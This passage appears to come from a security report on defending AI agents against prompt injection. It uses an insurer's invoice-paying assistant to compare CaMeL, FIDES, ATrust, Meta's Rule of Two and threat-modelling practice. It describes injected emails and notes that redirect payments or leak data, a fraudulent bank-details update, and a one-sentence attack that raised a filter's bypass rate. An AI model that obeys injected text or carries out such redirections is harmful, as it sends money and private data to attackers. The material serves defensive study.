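- **Trusted action:** the tool runs only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to call it, or any value that the rule says must be trusted.
- **Permitted flow:** the tool sends data only to people who may read it.

Tools that change something must satisfy the trusted action rule. Tools that send data out can satisfy either rule, because if only trusted text influenced a disclosure, the user presumably wanted it.

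Suppose a garage emails the insurer that it has replaced the windscreen for claim 4471, and asks for $340 to be paid into a certain account. A handler tells the assistant to deal with the email. Its context window then contains:

| Text | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and handler's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Customer's policy record | Trusted | Claims staff |
| Garage's email | Untrusted | Claims staff, the garage |
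| Anything the assistant now writes | Untrusted | Claims staff |

If the assistant tries to pay the $340, the software blocks the payment or asks the handler, because the email influenced the decision. The software also blocks the assistant from sending the garage a summary of the case, because the garage isn't allowed to read the policy record. If the assistant had read only the email, it could have sent the garage a reply quoting it.

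The software makes these decisions without reading the email, and it keeps the labels outside the context window, so no wording in the email can change them. But it refuses honest and dishonest garages alike. After the assistant reads one email, it can't make any payment in that conversation without approval, even on a different claim. Designers therefore try to keep outside text away from the model that chooses the actions.

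### CaMeL

Simon Willison proposed one such control, the *dual LLM pattern*, in 2023. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads outside text. The quarantined model's answers go into named variables, which the privileged model can pass to a tool but can't read.

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind that adds labels to this pattern. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. If the insurer used it and a handler asked for the invoice on claim 4471 to be paid, the steps would be:

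1. The privileged model reads the handler's request, but not the invoice, and writes a short program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, starts to run the program. It fetches the invoice and labels it as coming from the garage.
3. The quarantined model reads the invoice and returns an amount and an account number, each in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter labels both values as derived from the invoice.
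5. Before the payment, it compares the labels with the rule for the payment tool.
6. It then makes the payment, asks the handler, or stops.

The program might look like this:

```
invoice = get_invoice(claim=4471)
amount  = ask_quarantined("Total due?", invoice, Number)
account = ask_quarantined("Which account?", invoice, AccountNumber)
pay(amount, account)
```

If the insurer requires account numbers to come from its own records, this program fails at the payment, even if the number on the invoice is right. A program that looked up the garage's registered account instead would succeed.

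The dual LLM pattern alone would not have stopped the payment. In an example from Debenedetti and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An injection in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, so the document goes to the attacker even though the plan hasn't changed. In CaMeL, the address has a label showing that it came from the notes, so the interpreter can ask the user before sending the document.

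CaMeL guarantees that outside text can't make the interpreter use a tool that the program doesn't call, and that no call runs if it breaks its rule. Both guarantees hold even if an injection completely controls the quarantined model. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models CaMeL-style labels mathematically and proves a form of *noninterference*, which for secrecy means that changing data an observer isn't allowed to see never changes what the observer sees.

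The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and messaging. *ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) ran it with GPT-4o. Without a defence, 46.7% of attacks succeeded, and with CaMeL none did. However, when there was no attack, GPT-4o completed 70.9% of tasks without a defence and 33.9% with CaMeL.

Other papers report better results for CaMeL. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report a 67% completion rate, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance as comparable to an undefended agent's. Zhang and Lu were testing CaMeL as a competitor to their own system, and some of the loss they measured probably isn't inherent in CaMeL's design. It completed only 5% of the travel tasks in their test, although Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, classify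 90% of those tasks as ones where the planning model never needs to see the outside text. CaMeL is also slow because each task may involve writing a program, rewriting it after errors, and calling the second model several times (*ToolFence*, 2026).

The guarantee leaves several kinds of harm possible:

- **False values.** If the rule lets the amount come from the invoice, a garage can still inflate its bill, up to the handler's $500 limit.
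- **Misleading text.** An injection can make the quarantined model write a false summary, and the handler may act on it. Tallam and Miller give the example of a document with a hidden line asking for a file to be forwarded. A summary could repeat the line to a person, who might comply.
- **Bad requests.** CaMeL trusts whatever the user types, so it would also have trusted the prompt that an Anthropic employee pasted into Claude Code during the company's security exercise.
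- **Indirect signals.** If a program fetches a public page once for each fraud case against a customer, anyone who can count the visits learns the number of cases.

### FIDES and plans that depend on outside text

According to Kolluri and colleagues, a plan in CaMeL can't depend on what the tools return. This rules out a request such as "read the garage's email and do what's needed". FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, allows such requests but restricts what the agent can do afterwards. It hides a tool's result in a variable only if reading the result would make the label on the planning model's context stricter. The model may still open the variable, but its context then takes on the stricter label, and the rules block payments from then on.

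FIDES can also ask a quarantined model a question that has very few possible answers. For example, the planner might ask whether the garage's email requests a payment, and allow only yes or no. One bit is too little to hold an instruction, so the insurer could reasonably let the planner act on the answer. A dishonest garage can still get a yes, but it could also do that by sending an ordinary invoice.

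Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, leaving out these restricted answers because few of the tasks needed them. They measured task completion without attacks:

| Agent | Successful injections | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and rules | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
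| FIDES without rule checks | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| FIDES with rule checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Hiding text in variables stopped most of the attacks, but only the rule checks stopped them all. That result depends somewhat on what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successes against FIDES with rule checks. Costa and colleagues inspected such cases and discounted them because, for example, the rules permitted the action or the attack had only altered some text.

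Many of the banking tasks failed by design, because the user asks the agent to read a file and carry out the instructions in it, which the rules forbid. Other failures came from GPT-4o's poor handling of variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

These comparisons arguably overstate the drawbacks of labels, because few companies would let an undefended agent make payments unsupervised. Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted the tasks that an agent could finish without asking for any approval. With the model o3-mini, an agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3% of the AgentDojo tasks without asking for approval, and FIDES finished 50.1%. Their own system, Prudentia, which gives the planner information about the labels and rules, finished 59.1%.

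Prudentia can also ask the user to *endorse* a text, which relabels it as trusted. If an email contains ten tasks for the agent, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But if the user endorses an email without noticing an injection, Prudentia will treat every action that follows as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would catch harmful requests, but the studies of human approval suggest that many don't.

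### Six design patterns

A company can get some of the same protection without labelling every value by limiting what the agent can do. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can meet this standard reliably, so they describe six more limited designs. The examples here apply these designs to the insurer.

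| Pattern | Example | What an attacker's text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector: the model picks from a fixed list and never sees the result | A chatbot answers a customer with one of ten standard links | Get the wrong link |
| Plan then execute: the model fixes its tool calls before reading anything | Read today's invoices, then email a summary to the manager | Falsify the summary |
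| Map-reduce: a separate model reads each document and returns a simple value | Decide whether each attachment is an invoice | Get its own document counted as an invoice |
| Dual LLM: the planner handles outside text only through variables | Find the garage's address and send it a form | Supply a different address |
| Code then execute: the model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Pay the invoice on claim 4471 | Falsify a value that the rules accept |
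| Context minimisation: the software deletes the user's message before the model replies | Turn a customer's question into a database search, then answer from the results | Influence the search |

All of these restrictions have to be in place early enough. Dongol (2026) studies this timing with computer-checked proofs in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*. He compares an agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and controls but a model that never obeys outside text. The real agent counts as secure if it reveals nothing to an attacker that the imaginary one wouldn't.

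If the assistant reads a garage's email, then a customer's bank details, and only then loses its ability to send email, an injection in the garage's email can make it send out the bank details before the cutoff. Removing the email tool before the assistant reads the bank details is still too late if the assistant already holds private data from earlier work. Dongol proves that, for any plan, it is enough to remove every tool an injection could use no later than the first untrusted text and never restore those tools. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injection causes only one tool call.

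With this restriction, the assistant can't reply to an email after reading it. Dongol also points out that a system that blocked everything would count as secure under his definition, so a company has to test separately whether the agent can do its job. His proofs cover leaks but not an injection that sends $340 to the wrong account without revealing anything.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler still. It lists three properties that an agent may have:

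- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

In any one session, the agent may have at most two of these properties unless a person or some other reliable check supervises it. The insurer's claims agent reads strangers' letters, sees customers' files and can request payments, so it has all three and needs supervision. The lookup agent has only A and C if the insurer doesn't count a claim number as private data. An agent may also change its properties during a session. For example, it could search the web, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal files.

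A developer can apply this rule in a few minutes, without labelling any data. However, Willison objects in *New prompt injection papers* that an agent with only A and C can do damage without seeing any private data. Suppose the insurer has an agent that reads emails from garages and updates their phone numbers on its public website. A fraudster emails a new number for a popular garage, and customers who call it give him their card details. The rule allows this agent to read outside emails and change a public page unsupervised.

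Meta could reply that the website is a sensitive system, which would give the agent all three properties. But if B covers everything that would be harmful to change, nearly every useful agent that reads outside text and acts on it would need supervision. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to principles such as least privilege, and says it doesn't address less serious results of an injection, such as misinformation in an answer.

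### ATrust

Strict separation works worst when outside text contains instructions that the agent needs to follow. For instance, a website may require a verification code before it shows a bill. A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, has 60 shopping, everyday and programming tasks that often involve such instructions. In Zhang and Lu's tests without attacks, CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of five models.

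Zhang and Lu describe a user who asks an agent to transfer her whole bank balance to Alice, except for what she needs for her electricity bill. The balance is $1,810, and the agent has to get the bill from the electricity company's website, where an attacker has planted an injection. The filter PIGuard detected the injection and removed the entire page. The agent then guessed that the bill was $100 and transferred $1,710. The bill was $156.90, so the user could no longer pay it.

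ATrust, the paper's own system, tries to keep the useful part of the page. A small trained model splits each tool result into passages and marks each as related or unrelated to the task. It passes on the related passages and uses them, along with the user's request, to judge later results. A passage about the bill might help it recognise that a later message with a verification code is relevant. In this example, ATrust removed the injection and kept the bill, and the agent transferred the correct amount.

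The table shows Zhang and Lu's results with GPT-4o. Completion rates are for tasks without an attack. AuthGraph is another 2026 defence that uses data provenance.

| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 46.7% | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 33.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AuthGraph | 76% | 1% | 51% | 2% |
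| ATrust | 79.1% | 1.2% | 63.3% | 4.4% |

ATrust lacks CaMeL's guarantee, because a trained model decides what to let in and an attacker can try to fool it. Zhang and Lu tested this on AgentDyn with a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini. Ordinary attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time. The rate rose to 8.3% when an automated program improved the attacks, and to 12.1% when the researchers added the sentence "The following information sources are all trusted and useful". That is still much lower than the 50.2% without a defence, but attackers who put in more effort than adding one sentence might succeed more often.

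Relevance is also a poor test for the insurer's main problem, because a false account number on an invoice is still relevant to paying it. ATrust has a good chance of excluding an instruction to visit a fake login page, which has little to do with paying a bill. ATrust may suit an agent that researches windscreen prices, but payments still need the fixed rule on account numbers.

### Labels and rules written by people

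CaMeL and FIDES can guarantee only that the software follows its rules, given the labels on the data. Somebody still has to decide which data counts as trusted. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. This tests the mechanism clearly, but it is easier than labelling real data, because the insurer has no list of the fields that attackers will use.

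Labels can be too coarse. A claim record might contain the garage's registered account, entered by staff, and a notes field copied from the garage's emails. Labeling the whole record trusted means that an injection in the notes is trusted too, but if the whole record is untrusted, the assistant can't even pay the registered account. The insurer therefore needs to label each field separately, including any field a programmer adds later.

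The rules also need maintenance. Tallam and Miller note that each tool in CaMeL has its own policy, written as code, and that a large company may have hundreds of tools. They expect duplicated and inconsistent rules, and recommend keeping shared rules in one place. Debenedetti and colleagues themselves list the work of writing and maintaining rules among CaMeL's limitations. If a rule is too strict, handlers will get constant requests for approval, and somebody will eventually be tempted to loosen it for everyone.

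It is unclear how many companies track labels in real products. Kolluri and colleagues describe a much simpler rule in GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, which runs read-only tools automatically and asks the user about the rest. The principle behind labels does appear in OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), which tells companies to prevent untrusted text from authorizing consequential actions by itself. It gives the example of an invoice agent that finds a software subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may be permitted, but nobody asked the agent to commit the company to a new contract. A label wouldn't necessarily catch this, since the agent could make the same mistake after reading only trusted records.

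A sensible rule can still fail through a routine update. Suppose the insurer pays only registered accounts, and a fraudster posing as the garage emails to say that its bank details have changed. If an employee enters the new account number in the garage's record, it gets a trusted label and will pass every later check. The insurer can prevent this by calling the garage on a phone number it already has before changing the account.

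## Drawing a threat model for the whole system

The phone call to the garage protects a boundary that a diagram of the AI model alone would leave out. The insurer's threat model is its written record of data flows, risks and controls. It has to cover the whole system, from the web text used to train the downloaded model to the bank account that receives the $340.

### Boxes, arrows and four questions

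The insurer can draw its threat model in six steps:

1. List what the system must never do, such as pay an account that nobody has verified. Microsoft recommends setting limits like this early, and deciding what needs protection before considering particular attacks.
2. Draw a box for every person, program and store, including outsiders such as garages, and an arrow for everything that passes between them. Draw the system as it actually runs, since design documents often leave out later additions such as a shared notes file.
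3. Mark every arrow whose two ends the company trusts to different degrees.
4. At each marked arrow, ask who could have written this, who may read what comes out, whose permission the system is using, and what happens if the model is wrong.
5. Write down what the firewall and the login already check there, what they miss, and which control would cover it.
6. Follow outside text from where it enters to every payment, email or record it could affect.

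The questions cover the four assumptions behind conventional checks. Asking who wrote a text tests whether commands are separate from data, and asking who may read the output tests whether data is still under its original permissions. The question about permission is partly about the caller's intent. Asking about the model being wrong means no longer assuming that a program does only what its code specifies.

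One arrow in the diagram brings a garage's invoice into the context window. Anyone who can email the insurer could have written that invoice. Claims staff are allowed to read the assistant's answer, but the garage isn't. The assistant is using the handler's permission to pay up to $500, and if the model is wrong, a stranger could get the money. The login helps only with permission, and the firewall doesn't help with any of these issues.

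Microsoft would rank the resulting problems by potential harm and use likelihood only to choose the response. It argues that multiplying harm by likelihood makes rare disasters look negligible, although a one-in-a-million failure can happen thousands of times a day in a worldwide service. The multiplication works if it includes the number of uses. For example, if 400 claims staff each make 25 requests a day, a one-in-a-million failure will happen about once every 100 working days. But attackers repeat whatever works, so nobody can estimate the likelihood of an attack this way, and ranking attacks by harm is safer.

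### The crossings in the insurer's system

The table follows the data roughly in order, from training to payment and back to training.

| Crossing | What the firewall checks | What the login checks | What remains unchecked | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text to the published model | Who can reach the publisher's training network | Who can change the dataset | Who wrote each page, and why | Source records and filters at the publisher; limits on what the insurer's model may do |
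| Model repository to the insurer | The site's address | The publisher's account | Whether the file is the original, and whether it runs code | Pinned version, signature, data-only format |
| Claim files to fine-tuned weights | The route to the files | Whether the training software may read them | Which staff may see what the model learned | Intersection rule; letters without names or amounts |
| Model registry to inference server | The route between them | The deployment tool's account | Whether somebody replaced the file on the way | Signature check just before loading |
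| Prompts to rented hardware | The route to the provider | The insurer's account | Whether other customers share the cache, and who can read the memory | Separate caches, confidential computing |
| Letters and invoices to the document store | The route from the mail server | The indexing program's account | Who wrote each text | Author label on every chunk |
| Document store to context window | The route to the search software | The handler's identity | Whether she may read each chunk, and whether it contains instructions | Permission filter in the search, least-trusted-input rule |
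| One session's notes to the next | Only the route to the store | The assistant's account | Where the information came from | Source, date and permitted readers saved with each note |
| Lookup agent to garages and the parts catalogue | The destination | The insurer's account there | What the request reveals, and what the reply contains | Requests from a fixed list, prices as numbers |
| Assistant's answer to the handler's screen | Where images may load from | The handler's session | Whether a link contains private data | Plain text |
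| Garage's new bank details to its record | The employee's connection | Whether the employee may edit the record | Who supplied the account number | Call to a known phone number |
| Claims agent to payment agent | The route between them | The agent's token and the handler's limit | Which text supplied the account number | Integrity labels, registered accounts only |
| Payment agent to payment service | The route between them | A token for one payment | Whether the handler meant this payment | Approval of the exact amount and account |
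| Rated conversations to the next fine-tuning | The route to the saved chats | The account that gave the rating | Whose text the chats contain | Chats without outside text, dated copies |

The insurer can't inspect the web text behind its downloaded model. For components like this, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues suggest writing down and justifying an assumption about what an attacker could have done. The insurer might assume that strangers can influence the model's weights but not set them directly. It would then check that no single wrong output can move money without another control detecting it.

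### Why separate reviews miss a false account number

The fraudster who poses as a garage and emails new bank details shows why a threat model should cover the whole system. Suppose separate teams look after the documents, the assistant, the garage records and the payments, each team reviews only its own part, and nobody has yet introduced the phone call to confirm new bank details.

| Part of the system | What happens | What the team's review finds |
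|---|---|---|
| Document store | Software saves the email and labels it as outside text | The label is correct |
| Assistant | It summarises the claim, including the new account number, and saves the summary in the claim file | It paid nobody and contacted nobody outside |
| Garage records | An employee copies the number from the summary into the garage's record | The employee may edit the record |
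| Payments | The payment agent pays the registered account | The account matches and the handler approved the payment |

Each review is right about its own part. But the summary doesn't include the label marking the number as coming from outside, so the employee takes it for the company's own information. The handler's approval doesn't help either, because the account she sees matches the record.

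If the real garage replaces 20 windscreens a month and takes a month to complain, the insurer loses 20 × $340 = $6,800, even though no payment exceeds the $340 its token allows. A narrow token limits the size of each payment but not the number of payments that one false record can misdirect.

Deleting the email afterwards would leave the false number in the summary and the garage's record. The number might also be in a highly rated conversation queued for the next fine-tuning. Removing names and amounts from that conversation wouldn't remove an account number.

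Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues propose that each team describe what an attacker could do to the data it passes on, so that the next team can start from that description. The assistant's team would report that outsiders can influence its summaries, so the records team would know not to copy bank details from them. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues expect that an attacker's control will usually weaken as it passes from one component to the next, but in this case it grows. The fraudster starts with one email among thousands of documents and ends up choosing the exact account that the insurer pays, because an employee copied the number. A reviewer should therefore keep tracing a path even when the outsider's influence looks slight.

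*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, gives a similar example. An attacker compromises a scheduling tool that a customer support agent uses. The agent relies on permission decisions made at startup instead of checking each request, and weak segmentation then lets the attacker reach other agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies consider analysing components one at a time insufficient, and recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding dangerous interactions across a whole system.

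### Official guidance on firewalls and logins

All the main guides combine network and identity controls with other measures. The five countries' agencies want companies to manage AI security within their existing security programmes. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* sorts controls into 15 groups and applies 11 of them, including access control and network segmentation, at every stage from design to operation. According to Coker, OWASP advises designers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model can do and where its output can go.

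In NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) separate old problems from new ones most precisely. They go through NIST's general security goals and comment on what AI changes. For four of the six goals on identity and access, including authentication and physical access, they write that standard practices apply to securing AI systems. They give priority 1 to the other two, which are managing identities, because AI systems may need their own accounts, and setting permissions, because AI systems can interact unpredictably and may need new policies. The false invoice fits this division, because the login works but the permission is too broad.

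NIST is also writing *control overlays*, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI. It planned to release the first public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. On 20 October 2026, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still offered only a concept paper and an outline.

| Guidance | Latest version and status | Main weakness for the insurer |
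|---|---|---|
| NIST's control overlays | Concept paper from August 2025, outline from January 2026 | The outline covers predictive AI, not assistants or agents |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft from December 2025; NIST is reviewing comments | Suggests new permission policies without supplying them |
| Joint guidance from the five countries' agencies | Published May 2026 | Expects the agent itself to consider how far to trust its sources |
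| OWASP's list for language model applications | Third version, August 2026 | Ranks risks separately instead of following a path through several |
| Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* | Current web guidance, undated | Gives no measured results for its recommendations |
| RAND's lifecycle guide | Published 2026 | Ranks controls by the threats they address, not by measured effect |

Sorting incidents into categories can hide how they happened. In its separate list for agents, OWASP (2025) puts the GitHub demonstration under supply chain vulnerabilities. But Invariant Labs found no flaw in the server's code, so a company that inspected its suppliers' software would have missed the problem. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) argues more generally that the lists from NIST, OWASP and the research organisation MITRE each cover only part of the risk, and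 offers Cisco's own framework as the remedy.

The joint guidance is also stricter than many companies will want. It recommends agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which rules out an assistant that reads customers' files and requests payments. Yet it explains how to get human approval for high-impact actions, presumably for companies that give agents riskier tasks. The insurer could follow its advice to deploy agents gradually by starting with one that sorts incoming mail.

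Nobody appears to have tested whether companies that follow any of these guides suffer smaller losses. OWASP has at least compared its experts' rankings with thousands of real incidents. Prompt injection would not make the top ten by incident count alone. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to prevent it, so few successful attacks become public. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried it or few victims had noticed. Incident counts show which failures are common, but they don't measure how well any control prevents them.

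RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* ranks controls by a weighted sum of the threats each one addresses. With equal weights, a control that slightly reduces five threats would rank above one that eliminates a single serious threat. The report also credits network segmentation with reducing membership inference. Segmentation can keep intruders away from the server, but someone with a valid account can still query the model. The joint guidance acknowledges the wider problem that gaps in current test methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. Tests of single controls, such as permission filters in document searches, provide better evidence.

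### What to change first

Before anything else, the insurer should close any server that accepts requests without a login, since an attacker needs no knowledge of AI to use one. The order after that is a judgment, because no study compares these changes with each other:

1. **Reduce each agent's permissions and give it its own identity.** This limits the loss whatever the cause. OWASP's 2026 list moved excessive agency, its term for agents with too much power, from sixth place to third.
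2. **Check permissions inside the document search.** Without this, staff can see forbidden text during ordinary work, even if nobody attacks.
3. **Set fixed rules for payments and for changes to bank details.** Ordinary software can enforce the payment rules whatever the model has read. They come after the search because a loss here usually requires an attacker or a serious mistake.
4. **Restrict outgoing connections and show answers as plain text.** This blocks the last step of many data thefts, but somebody first has to work out which destinations each agent needs. It also does nothing about payments to the wrong account.
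5. **Save the source of every document, summary and note.** This prevents little by itself, but the insurer needs it to clean up after an attack and to apply integrity labels.
6. **Pin and sign model files, and keep dated copies.** The work is fairly quick, but attackers rarely replace well-known models. A company that often downloads new ones should do this earlier.
7. **Track labels through the whole system.** This gives the strongest guarantees, but it takes the most work and can prevent agents from finishing legitimate tasks. The insurer can begin with payments.

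Injection filters are worth switching on if the provider offers them, but they aren't worth much staff time, because attacks adapted to them got past most of the filters researchers tested.

A small chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, with no private data and no tools, can skip nearly all of this, including delegated tokens, permission filters and integrity labels. It still needs a spending cap because strangers can run up the bill, a risk that OWASP moved from tenth place to sixth in its ranking. The website should display the chatbot's replies as plain text so that they can't run code in a visitor's browser. Somebody should check its answers regularly, since misinformation is among the most common kinds of incident in OWASP's data. Visitors may still type in private details, so the company should limit who can read the saved chats and how long it keeps them.
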